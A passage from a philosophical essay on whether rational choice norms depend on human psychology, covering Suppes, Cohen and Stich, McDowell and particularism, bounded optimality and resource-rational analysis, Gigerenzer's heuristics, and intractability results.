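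Suppes thinks such experience works through association. When someone asks whether it will rain in Paris tomorrow morning, the words activate memories that point to rain or to dry weather with different strengths. If the strengths total 6 for rain and 4 for dry weather, the person's probability of rain is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. The brain keeps the strengths but little record of the experiences that produced them, so the physicist could not list all the experiences behind a prediction.

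This is a good argument that rational belief takes more than coherence, but it doesn't show that what's missing is human psychology. Suppes notes that one can check whose predictions are more accurate, which means comparing probabilities with what happens. A Martian with as good a record as the physicist's would deserve as much trust, however its mind worked.

Suppes's account of choice starts from evidence that people know little about their own thinking. He draws on reviews by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the best known from 1977. In the studies he lists, people could not explain why they liked a political candidate or a detergent, why they had chosen an occupation, or why they had married or divorced. His favourite example is buying a house. A family can say how much it will spend, how old a house it will accept and how close to a school it wants to be. After a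 wide search, it has a short list on which no house is better than all the others. It then picks one, but its explanation of that choice is nearly always inadequate. People overlook this because they remember the intermediate results, such as calling the agent and paying the deposit, and mistake them for the thinking that connected them.

In Suppes's own account of choice, habit removes most options before the person considers them. He preferred wine to beer, so when ordering from a menu he thought only about which wine to have. Free association then settles what habit leaves open, as when a house reminds someone of happy summers. He recommends letting associations do this as easily as possible, writing that "Only the inept are mindful of their final choices". He rejects both maximising utility, even among the options that habit leaves, and Herbert Simon's alternative of settling for an option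 that is good enough.

The account is closer to the expected utility rule than it sounds. Suppes shows that one can define an option's momentary utility as the total strength of its associations at that moment. An advertisement or a smell can change these utilities from one minute to the next, but the person still chooses the option with the highest one.

The recommendation also needs a standard that doesn't come from the psychology. Suppes cites a 1991 experiment by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler as evidence that brooding can make choices worse. When students analysed their reasons for liking various strawberry jams, their ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters. The experimenters could call these ratings worse only because they had the experts' ratings as a standard.

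### From "is" to "ought"

Suppes extends his empirical thesis about rational choice to norms in a single sentence, without a separate argument. The standard objection comes from David Hume, whose theory of association Suppes admired. Hume's point is that statements about what is the case do not by themselves entail any statement about what ought to be. If psychologists found that every family chooses its house by free association, they would still need another premise to conclude that families should choose that way.

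Suppes could answer that norms have to come from somewhere. He opens his lecture by declaring dead Kant's programme, which tried to ground science and mathematics in principles that we know independently of experience. If pure reason can't supply the norms of choice, human experience is the obvious alternative. Defenders of the short formula need a source for their norms too. Even Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments rely on the premise that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have for free, which people accept because it seems obvious to them.

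The answer is somewhat persuasive against the view that the axioms are self-evident. But it explains how people come to accept norms, not what makes those norms correct. Suppes points out that when people are asked whether 49 + 13 equals 61, they use a few small tricks without consulting the logical foundations of arithmetic. A psychologist explaining their answers has to study those tricks, but the sum is 62 whichever tricks they use.

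Suppes (1981) makes a more modest criticism in an earlier lecture, *The Limits of Rationality*. He treats expected utility as the most developed theory of rationality and distinguishes between using it to describe an organism's internal computations, to predict behaviour, and to advise on weighty decisions. He says the advice is limited because consistent calculations don't guarantee judgement or wisdom. Aristotle's rational man acts for good reasons, and it was far from clear how to combine that requirement with the formula. A person could agree with all of this and keep the formula as part of a longer theory, but the additions might be about evidence and value, with no mention of human psychology.

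### Cohen's argument from intuition

Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, had already argued for the step that Suppes merely asserted. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), he responded to psychologists whose experiments seemed to show that people reason badly in systematic ways. Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes several of these experiments and sides with the psychologists.

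In one experiment, Peter Wason, Philip Johnson-Laird and their colleagues showed people four cards, each with one half covered. Two cards had the left half visible and two had the right half visible. In each pair, one visible half had a circle and the other didn't. The participants had to say which covered halves they needed to see to check whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right could break the rule. Of 128 university students, five chose those two cards. The most common mistakes were to choose both cards with a visible circle, or only the card with a circle on the left.

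Cohen argues that we justify a norm of reasoning by consulting intuitions, which are people's immediate and untutored inclinations to judge that a particular inference is good or bad. He takes the norms to be the simplest set of principles that fits most of these judgements. We can disregard the judgements that don't fit, much as physicists tolerate small departures from the ideal gas laws. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium.

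To describe people's competence, meaning their underlying ability to reason rather than their performance on a particular occasion, a psychologist has to use the same intuitions and look for the simplest principles that fit them. The psychologist will therefore end up with the same theory. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and we would have to revise the norms to match. It follows that normal people are fundamentally rational. Cohen accepts that they make mistakes, but compares these to slips of the tongue, which people make even when they know the grammar of their language.

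Some evidence fits this picture. When Johnson-Laird and two colleagues used envelopes and the rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 of 24 people chose correctly. People seem to have the ability, though they often fail to apply it to circles. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, adds that people are much better at recognising rational conclusions than at producing them. If the mind worked on principles unrelated to valid reasoning, we would expect people to do badly at both. Dawes suggests that people often go wrong because they represent only part of the problem.

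Other results fit less well. Some participants in the card experiment uncovered the card they had ignored, saw a circle on its left, and agreed that the rule was false. They still insisted that they had not needed to look at it. They failed to recognise their mistake even with the evidence in front of them, which looks unlike a slip of the tongue.

In his main reply, Stich accepts the comparison with grammar and uses it against Cohen. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and so, to a lesser degree, do an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter. Whether competence in reasoning varies in the same way is an empirical question. If it does, Cohen's method yields several sets of norms. Nobody needs to decide whether French or Korean is correct, but we do have to ask which norms of reasoning are right.

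Cohen could say that each person's competence sets the standard for that person, but then a stupid inference would be rational for anyone whose competence allowed it. He could instead let the majority set the standard, but most people probably ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. For example, pupils with the highest marks in one test will usually do somewhat worse in the next, even if nothing about them has changed. Stich says that if most people ignore this tendency, most people infer badly.

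He prefers a standard he had developed with Nisbett, under which we judge an inference by the principles that experts in the relevant kind of reasoning accept after reflection. This explains why sensible people give up their intuitions about regression when they learn what statisticians think. The standard still ties the norms to human minds, though only to those of experts, and it depends on how we identify the experts. If statisticians count as experts because their methods predict well, then the standard ultimately rests on successful prediction.

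In *Without Good Reason* (1996), the philosopher Edward Stein argues that a theory of how people should reason need not match a theory of their reasoning competence. When people revise their principles on reflection, they draw on philosophical arguments and scientific theories as well as intuitions about particular inferences. A theory of competence only has to describe what is in people's heads, so it may differ from the principles they would endorse after that reflection.

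Cohen has a better answer to the is-ought objection than Suppes does. He says a theory of norms is no more about intuitions than physics is about meter readings. Intuitions are evidence, and they are already judgements about how one ought to reason, so nobody has to derive an "ought" from a purely psychological "is". But this answer undermines his conclusion. Meters can be badly calibrated, and if intuitions are evidence for something beyond themselves, a whole population's intuitions can be misleading. The population's competence might be faulty, and experiments might help to show this. Human minds would then matter to how we discover norms, but the norms themselves might be the same for everyone. To exclude that possibility, Cohen would have to say that human intuitions make the norms correct, which brings back both the is-ought objection and Stich's question about whose intuitions count.

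Stich reconstructs an evolutionary argument for human rationality from remarks by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and rejects both its premises. The premises are that natural selection favours ways of reasoning that usually produce true beliefs, and that such ways of reasoning are rational. Together they imply that evolved creatures like us reason rationally. In experiments by John Garcia and colleagues, rats that consumed food or water with a distinctive flavour and then received a sickening dose of radiation avoided that flavour afterwards. Other laboratories found that rats did so even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. Most illnesses in wild rats may well have nothing to do with distinctive flavours. If so, a rat that "infers" that the food was to blame will usually be wrong, but selection could still favour the habit because poison is so dangerous.

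Expected utility offers a simple explanation of why such caution can be sensible. Suppose one suspect flavour in ten is poisonous, and eating poison is a hundred times as bad as missing a meal. Eating is then, on average, ten times as bad as abstaining, even though the belief that the food is poisonous is usually false. Here we judge the strategy by the short rule and use evolution only to explain why rats have it.

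Stich challenges the second premise with the example of a toad that learns in one trial to avoid a noxious millipede but keeps swallowing air-gun pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. The toad's way of judging food usually works because few toads ever encounter pellets, but it is hard to call that method rational when it leads the toad to eat them. People may likewise apply inherited ways of reasoning to problems their ancestors never faced. One could save the argument by defining rational reasoning as whatever natural selection favours. But psychologists who report irrationality judge people by the standards of logic, probability theory and decision theory, so this definition would not persuade them.

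### Knowing how to go on

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) starts from the person who reliably gets things right and asks what that person knows, so his argument doesn't require that most people reason well. He discusses moral conduct, but he takes a moral outlook to be a form of practical rationality because it shapes what a person sees as a reason for acting.

Someone might miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for friends explains the act, but the same person has other concerns, and on another evening one of those should take priority. Kindness itself sometimes requires upsetting one person because another has a right to something. McDowell thinks that no ranking of concerns fixed in advance would give the right answer in every case. However subtle the rules were, they would eventually give a result that their author thought was wrong, even though the author's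 outlook had not changed. A good person decides by seeing one fact about the situation, such as the friend's distress, as the one that matters.

This is the claim that right action is uncodifiable. If it is true, no short formula whose only input is a plain description of the situation will identify the right act. But the expected utility rule also takes a utility function as input, so it isn't a formula of that kind. A mathematical function can exist even if no finite text defines it. A person's values might be like that, and the rule would still be to maximise their expected utility. Uncodifiability would then be the most extreme version of the length claim.

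McDowell rejects the idea that a good person weighs reasons, but the formula could probably still fit such a person's choices. When a courageous person sees that the situation demands a rescue, the danger no longer counts as a reason to run away, not even an outweighed one. The expected utility rule always includes the chance of being killed. Yet McDowell grants in a note that whether courage requires facing a risk depends on how grave the risk is compared with the importance of the goal. A brave woman might accept a small risk of drowning to save a child and refuse the same risk to save a hat. Her choices would vary with the stakes in the usual way, so an observer could probably find utilities that fit them. She and the maximiser would still differ in how they see the situation, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover that difference.

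McDowell's deeper argument, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is about what it takes to follow any rule. Suppose a pupil has learned the instruction "add 2" and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and sincerely believes that this is going on in the same way. Everything the pupil did up to 1000 was consistent with both this continuation and the correct one. We gain no confidence about what the pupil will do next by supposing that a proper grasp of the rule works like a machine in the mind and guarantees the right continuation, because our only evidence for the machine is the pupil's behaviour so far.

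We are still confident, and McDowell thinks we are right to be. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he says that our confidence rests on "the whirl of organism", Cavell's phrase for the responses humans share, including a sense of what is similar to what. Arithmetic depends on these responses as much as kindness does, but this is easier to overlook because people hardly ever disagree about sums. So a person who can't give a formula for why the friend's distress matters most tonight isn't falling short of a standard that mathematicians meet.

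The argument applies to the expected utility rule too, because anyone who uses the rule has to multiply and add. It applies equally to Newton's law of gravitation, yet nobody concludes that the motion of the planets depends on human psychology. The criterion claim is true only if the right act itself varies with how the agent's mind works, and the example of Wittgenstein's pupil gives no reason to think that it does.

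The pupil does show that an instruction in words is short only for readers who will take it in the intended way, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. "Add 2" is enough for us, but a creature that found it natural to follow 1000 with 1004 would need a longer explanation, and might misunderstand that too. Nobody knows how long a manual would have to be to translate between a human sense of similarity and a very different one.

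McDowell replies that the is-ought objection assumes a standpoint he thinks we cannot occupy. On his view, a good person who sees a friend's trouble as the fact that matters already sees a reason to help. Her state therefore can't be divided, as the critic wants, into a neutral perception that the friend is in trouble and a separate desire to help. Someone else can understand how she sees the situation only by sharing that view of it, or at least imagining it. McDowell therefore never tries to derive an "ought" from a neutral "is". If the critic complains that someone outside the practice could not verify that it is rational, he replies that deductive logic has no such outside guarantee either.

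This position is consistent, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to base norms on psychology. McDowell takes human nature to be the life we share and understand from within, and a laboratory description would leave out what he thinks matters about it. He also leaves open whether one way of seeing things might be objectively right. If one is, our shared human responses let us recognise the standard, as eyes let us recognise colours, but they do not determine what the standard is.

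### A pattern that someone could state

Several philosophers who drew on McDowell became particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles. (McDowell tends not to use the label.) Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to them in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). The paper starts from how plain facts change our moral judgements. We think an act wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, then right when we learn that keeping the promise would have led to someone's death, then wrong again when we learn that breaking it led to many more deaths.

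People learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, because learners would have no pattern to pick up. So there must be a pattern, and if finite minds can learn it, someone could in principle state it.

Their opponents defend shapelessness, which *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defines as the thesis that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare reasons with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no concept of purpose, so a physicist using only the terms of physics would see no reason to group them together. Anyone who has wanted to open a tin would see the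 reason at once. McDowell had made the related point that it is remarkable that pupils can apply what they have learned to new cases after so little instruction, but it would be no less remarkable if they had to guess a universal formula from the same few examples. It is easier to believe that the teaching sharpens a sense of similarity that they already share with the teacher.

The two sides disagree less about length than it appears. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. So a list of every possible situation in full detail, with the right act beside each, would be a true generalisation of a sort. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides agree that such a list doesn't count as a principle. It would be hugely long and full of irrelevant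 detail, and would not explain why any act was right. Richard Holton's version of particularism allows that each moral truth is explained by some principle, but denies that any finite set of principles explains them all.

The argument from learning shows more than the list does. A person's brain is finite, so their dispositions to judge new cases presumably have a finite description, but that description might have to be about as long as a description of the brain. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore give a good reason to expect that some rule lies behind the judgements people can learn to make, but they give no reason to expect that the rule is short.

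We can estimate how much of the rule comes from teaching. Suppose a teacher goes through a fixed list of a thousand cases and says only "right" or "wrong" about each. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, so a given pupil can end up with one of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules. The teacher's answers therefore contribute at most a thousand bits of information, about as much as a short paragraph. Real teachers also explain themselves, which adds more. If pupils still learn to handle cases nobody discussed with them, either the complete rule is short or they brought much of it with them. McDowell's shared human nature would be what they brought. A rule that seems brief when one person teaches it to another could then be very long when written out for a reader who lacks that background.

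That would support the access claim, because the natural place to look for the missing part is in human minds, but it wouldn't change the expected utility rule. Suppose someone wrote out the whole pattern in a thousand pages, and it matched what good people judge. An agent unsure which situation it was in would still need to know how to act on a 70% chance that page 12 applied and a 30% chance that page 600 did. The pages might contain a special rule for such cases. If they didn't, the agent could use them to assign utilities and then apply the one-line expected utility rule.

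## A short rule with the mind's limits written into it

Someone with a thousand pages of human values and a one-line rule for applying them would still need time to do the calculations. Leonard Savage worried about this problem in 1967, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. He imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. His axioms require people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the bettor would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but could not show it.

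One way to allow for the mind's limits is to apply the rule to procedures for deciding instead of to acts. The agent should use the procedure with the best results among those its mind can carry out. This rule is still short, but applying it now also requires facts about the mind.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

The idea goes back to 1955, when Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing the well-informed "economic man" with a chooser of limited knowledge and ability. An animal's top speed limits what it can do, but nobody considers the animal irrational for that. Simon treated limits on computing power the same way. He wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

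Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He tried a similar rule on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a player who looked only for clearly winning positions and checked the opponent's replies had to examine fewer than a hundred.

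Simon answers the objection that satisficing wastes opportunities. A man who will take anything above $15,000 for his house treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, although he would rather have $25,000. But Simon points out that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell by the third day. The last offer will average $15,000, so on the second day he should accept anything higher. Half the time the second offer will be higher, averaging $17,500. Otherwise he waits and gets $15,000 on average. Turning down the first offer therefore gets him $16,250 on average, so on the first day he should accept only an offer above that. If he wants the highest average price, the expected utility rule itself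 implies that he should take the first offer that is good enough, with a threshold that falls each day.

To calculate these levels, however, the seller has to know how likely each offer is. Simon's own seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities. Simon thought that people generally don't know the costs of further search either, and don't have fixed weights for comparing, say, a job's salary with its climate. A satisficer can still choose without such weights, by setting a separate level for each and taking a job that meets both.

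Simon conceded that to call one procedure more rational than another, we usually need a broader criterion that covers both.

### From the best act to the best program

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines such a criterion, describing an agent as a program running on a machine. A perfectly rational chess player would always make the move with the highest expected score. No program on an ordinary computer can do this under tournament rules, because searching every continuation to the end would take too long. Calculating the ideal amount of thinking before each move doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

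Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over whole programs:

best *l* = arg max *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), for *l* in *L*(*M*)

Here *L*(*M*) is the set of programs that the machine *M* can run. *V* is the expected utility of running the program *l* on *M* in the environments **E**, weighted by their probabilities. A program with the highest value is bounded-optimal. *V* already accounts for any time the program spends deciding how to decide, because the world keeps changing while it runs. This avoids an endless series of decisions about how long to think about how long to think, which removes one possible source of the paradox Savage feared.

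In simple settings, the best program is easy to identify. With a fixed deadline, it is the single most reliable procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time carries the same penalty, it is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has three procedures for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of eight seconds, it should use the slowest. A machine that runs at half the speed needs 4, 10 and 14 seconds, so under the same deadline it should use the first, the only one that finishes in time.

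The two machines handle the same letters for the same rewards, but they should read a letter in different ways and may send it to different bins. This looks like a case of the criterion claim, that the right choice can differ between agents who differ only in their minds. Whether it is one depends on what counts as an option. If the options are the bins, both machines have the same ones, and the criterion claim is true of them. If the options are programs, the slower machine has fewer that finish in time, and each machine takes its best option, as the old rule requires. Defenders of the old rule already accept that a man who can't swim doesn't have the option of swimming out to a drowning child.

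But Savage's bettor can say the right digit of pi as easily as a wrong one, and lacks only a practical way to work out which is right. King Carl's attack on the Russians was irrational because it succeeded only by luck, and a correct guess about pi would also be luck. That favours the bounded standard. A defender of the ideal standard can reply that Carl had no evidence that a blizzard was coming, whereas the bettor knows the definition of pi and has only failed to work out the digit from it. So the disagreement is about whether failing to work something out excuses someone in the same way as never having been told it.

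### What psychology has to supply

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to human brains. They define the best heuristic (a simple procedure for deciding) for a brain *B* in a single situation as

best *h* = arg max { E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*, *ρ*, *λ*)] }, for *h* in *H*(*B*)

E stands for an average over what might happen. Both averages depend on the heuristic, the brain, the environment, and what the person observes and believes at the start.

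| Term | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | how good the resulting decision is | the person's utility function |
| *H*(*B*) | the heuristics this brain can carry out | psychology: its basic operations, speed and working memory |
| *t*, *ρ* | how long the heuristic runs, and how much attention and memory it ties up | psychology |
| *λ* | what a unit of that attention would be worth elsewhere | psychology and the person's circumstances |
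| Environment | which situations arise, and what follows from each decision | facts about the world, as far as experience and evolution have adapted the person to them |

The formula still fits on one line, but applying it requires describing much of the human mind. That description could be very long, and a list of what the person wants would not contain it. The critics of the one-line answer are right in this respect, because two people could agree on everyone's values and probabilities and still need psychology to settle which way of deciding is best.

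Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, so people can use those instead of solving this equation before choosing. Since experience is limited, they also offer a version in which the heuristic is the best one given the available information about the environment. They call bounded optimality a realistic normative standard for mental strategies. But they describe resource rationality, their name for the principle, as a method for building models of the mind rather than a new standard for judging people, so using the formula to say how people ought to decide goes beyond what they propose.

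### How many samples are enough

A small gamble shows how the effort of thinking changes the answer. Bet A pays 1 with an unknown probability *p*, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Bet B pays 1 whenever A doesn't pay. Before choosing, the person can look at *k* sample outcomes, and then picks whichever bet won more of them.

With one sample, the person backs A with probability *p* and then wins with probability *p*, or backs B with probability 1 − *p* and then wins with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of winning is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which averages 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 over all values of *p*. With three samples, the majority favours A with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and the same calculation gives an average of 70%. Even someone who knew *p* exactly would win only 75% of the time, because the better bet sometimes loses.

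| Samples | Chance of winning | Gain per added sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.750 | |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible benefit of sampling. One sample is therefore better than three if the penalty for each sample is more than about 0.017, and a blind guess is better than one sample if the penalty is more than 0.167.

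In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues used calculations of this kind to explain a puzzle about human judgement. In one experiment, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction from real baking times, but individual answers varied about as much as the baking times themselves, as if each person had recalled only one cake or a few. Other experiments found that repeated guesses by the same person also have independent errors, so the variation probably doesn't arise only because different people know different cakes.

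A person who only has to choose between two options doesn't need an accurate estimate of *p*, just an idea of which side of one half it is on, so they can use far fewer samples than the hundreds or thousands statisticians often use to estimate a distribution. Sampling also takes time. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, takes one second to act, and earns a dollar for each correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. Guessing allows 100 choices and earns about $50. Taking one sample before each choice, at one second per sample, leaves time for only 50 choices, which earn about $33. When a wrong choice loses as much as a correct one earns, guessing earns nothing on average, and Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

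If the samples are spins of a wheel that the person pays to watch, the old rule already covers the problem, because it can treat buying a sample like any other act. The new formula is needed when the samples come from the person's own memory. An ideal agent has already taken every memory into account effortlessly, while a human being has to recall them one at a time. Suppose two women have the same memories. The first to come to mind favours A, and the next two favour B. One woman recalls slowly, so she stops after one memory and bets on A. The other recalls three and bets on B. Both have decided well under the resource-rational formula, but under the old rule one of them has made a mistake, because their shared evidence supports only one bet unless the two are tied.

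The philosopher David Thorstad's book *Inquiry under bounds* (2024) suggests a way to separate these verdicts. Following Simon, Thorstad distinguishes the question of what to believe, prefer or intend from the question of how to find out. He argues that a theory of bounded rationality needs above all an account of rational inquiry. His own account is consequentialist: the reasons for and against an inquiry come from its consequences. One could then use the new formula for inquiry and keep the old one for preferences, saying that the first woman was rational to stop when she did while leaving open whether her memories as a whole support a preference for A.

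### Heuristics without optimisation

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the search for a best procedure. In his theory of ecological rationality, the mind has a toolbox of simple heuristics, and using one is rational if it works well enough in the environment where the person uses it. He and two colleagues object that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added", so adding the time and effort of thinking to the problem makes it harder to solve.

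Gigerenzer's most striking evidence consists of cases in which people do better by knowing less. In 2002 he and Daniel Goldstein analysed the recognition heuristic, which applies when someone has to say which of two cities is larger and has heard of only one of them. The heuristic is to choose the familiar one. Suppose there are 100 cities, and the heuristic is right 80% of the time when it applies. Someone who recognises both cities is right 60% of the time from other knowledge, and someone who recognises neither guesses. A person who has heard of all 100 cities will then be right about 60% of the pairs. For a person who has heard of only 50, about half the pairs contain one familiar city, a quarter contain two, and a quarter contain none. That person's accuracy is

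0.505 × 0.8 + 0.2475 × 0.6 + 0.2475 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68

The person who knows less does better because people talk more about large cities, so having heard of a city is a clue to its size, and someone who has heard of every city can no longer use that clue. The effect depends on recognition being a better guide than the person's other knowledge, so it would disappear for someone who had studied population figures. The effect is also consistent with the theorem that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, since such an agent would remember how often it had heard of each city and could still use that as a clue.

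Gigerenzer ranks procedures by their average success in an environment when he claims that 68% is better than 60%. Russell and Subramanian do too, but they also define a best procedure. Gigerenzer breaks more sharply with decision theory over coherence. If a heuristic works well where people use it, he doesn't think it matters much whether the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms.

### Finding the best procedure

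Only finitely many programs fit in a machine's memory, so at least one always meets the bounded standard of being the best the machine can run, but something still has to find it. Lieder and Griffiths assign most of that search to evolution and learning. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) asked whether this makes the search any easier.

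They start with a set of situations, a set of actions, and a measure of how good each action is in each situation. The task is to find a mind of a given type that chooses well enough on average and doesn't cost too much to run. For resource-rational minds, and also for Gigerenzer's toolboxes, they proved that the task is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling problems. (A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

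The proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard, in which we have a list of possible teams of three people and must pick teams so that everyone is on exactly one. Rich and colleagues show how to quickly turn any such problem into a problem of designing a mind, so that a solution to the design problem gives a solution to the team problem. The result covers any required level of success above zero, so asking for a mind that is merely good enough doesn't avoid the difficulty. Van Rooij and Wright had made a related argument with Todd Wareham in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (2012), that a psychologist can't rescue an intractable theory of what the mind computes by adding that it does so with heuristics.

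A classical maximiser applies the expected utility rule to every possible action. Its program is easy to find because it is short and never changes. Evolution would only have to produce that one program, but the resulting creature would think far too slowly, and a mind that runs quickly may be very hard to discover.

This doesn't refute the bounded definition, because "the best program this brain can run" may be well defined even if nobody can find it, like perfect play in chess. But it weakens the common argument that we should prefer the bounded standard because the ideal one is impossible to meet. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. It suggests that no fast method works in every possible environment, but our ancestors had to cope with only one, and Rich and colleagues themselves suspect that the real world is easier than the worst case.

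The proof of NP-hardness is complete, but the conclusion that no fast method exists depends on the assumption that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast method of solution. Nobody has proved this, so the conclusion remains conditional. (Extending it to evolution also requires the common assumption that random search offers no way around the difficulty.)

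Other hardness results relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the hypothesis false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, a computer has checked the proof, and other researchers posted simpler ones within days. Claims about the mind that depended on the hypothesis have lost that support. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP. The theorems of Rich and colleagues are unaffected, because a problem can take less than exponential time and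 still have no fast method.

### Costs that can fit any behaviour

Critics also suspect that a theory with a term for mental effort can make anything look rational. In the gamble with bets A and B, taking one sample is optimal if the effort of each sample is valued at between 0.017 and 0.167. Taking three is optimal if the value is between 0.007 and 0.017, and guessing blindly is optimal if it is above 0.167. Nobody can observe this value directly, so a theorist could always choose one that fits.

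The theory becomes testable if the cost must stay fixed when something else changes. If the prize rises from 1 to 10, each sample adds ten times as much value, and three samples are better than one whenever a sample costs less than 0.167. So any cost that explains why the man took one sample for the small prize implies that he should take at least three for the large one. If he still takes one, he isn't resource-rational, unless the theorist finds independent evidence that a larger prize makes thinking more costly for him.

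Some predictions of this kind have failed. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, earning rewards that depend on speed and accuracy. Researchers calculated when a viewer should stop watching to earn the most per second, and found that people watch for longer than that. Adding a dislike of mistakes to people's utility functions could explain this, but that explanation would need its own test. Lieder and Griffiths tell modellers to revise their assumptions when predictions fail. But once modellers have made a reasonable attempt to model the mind's limits accurately, they may stop revising and accept that people fall short of the optimum.

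The set of feasible heuristics can cause the same trouble as the costs. If a woman always adds up her restaurant bill wrongly, and the theorist decides that her method is the only one her brain can run, that method is automatically her best. Cohen had a similar difficulty when he let each person's own competence set the norms of reasoning. A bounded theory avoids this problem only by saying what else she could have done, including what she could have learned to do and with how much effort. If an afternoon's practice would correct her arithmetic, a better method was available to her in one sense, though perhaps not on the evening she paid the bill.

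Her bills alone may not reveal which methods her brain can run, since many mental processes can produce the same answers. The essay *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) discusses work by Patricia Rich and three colleagues, who showed that inferring mental processes from behaviour is intractable even with complete and error-free observations. Here too the difficulty concerns a general method for all cases, and psychologists can use other evidence to narrow the possibilities in a particular case. For example, two methods of adding up a bill that give the same total may take different amounts of time.

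## Whether the formula says anything before outcomes are described

Like a flexible cost of thinking, the original expected utility rule might make any choice look rational, because it doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. The earlier examples used simple outcomes: the walker ends up wet or dry, and the scholar holds one of three contracts. But whether someone's choices fit a utility function depends on how finely we describe their options, and the axioms don't determine the level of detail.

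### A utility function for any behaviour

No utility function over the three contracts fits the scholar who paid for three trades and ended up with the original contract. But we could instead assign utilities to acts at particular moments. We give accepting the first trade a utility of 1 and everything else the scholar could have done at that moment a utility of 0, then do the same for the second and third trades. The scholar then maximises utility at every step, but so does a sleepwalker or a thermostat if we assign 1 to whatever it does.

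The obvious reply is that this function is useless. It predicts nothing, because nobody can write it down until the scholar has acted. The scholar can't use it to decide either, because the 1 goes to whichever act the scholar ends up choosing. A function that gives 1 to taking the umbrella on Monday implies nothing about Tuesday. The first walker's utilities, by contrast, explain taking the umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6 and also imply that the walker should leave it at home when the chance is 0.4, since leaving it is then worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, against 5 for taking it. If the walker still prefers to take it, we had the utilities wrong.

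Defenders of the construction answer that nobody has to wait for the scholar to act. Given a program that reproduces the scholar's behaviour, we can run it, see which act it is about to select, give that act a utility of 1, and then choose the act with the highest utility. This adds only a few lines to the program, and it puts every agent that a computer can simulate into one format, which may help in proving general theorems. But the simulation has already selected the act before anyone assigns a utility, so the utilities play no part in selecting it. The formula is still short, but its input is now a complete model of the scholar. It also can't be used to advise the scholar, because nothing the scholar does could count as a mistake.

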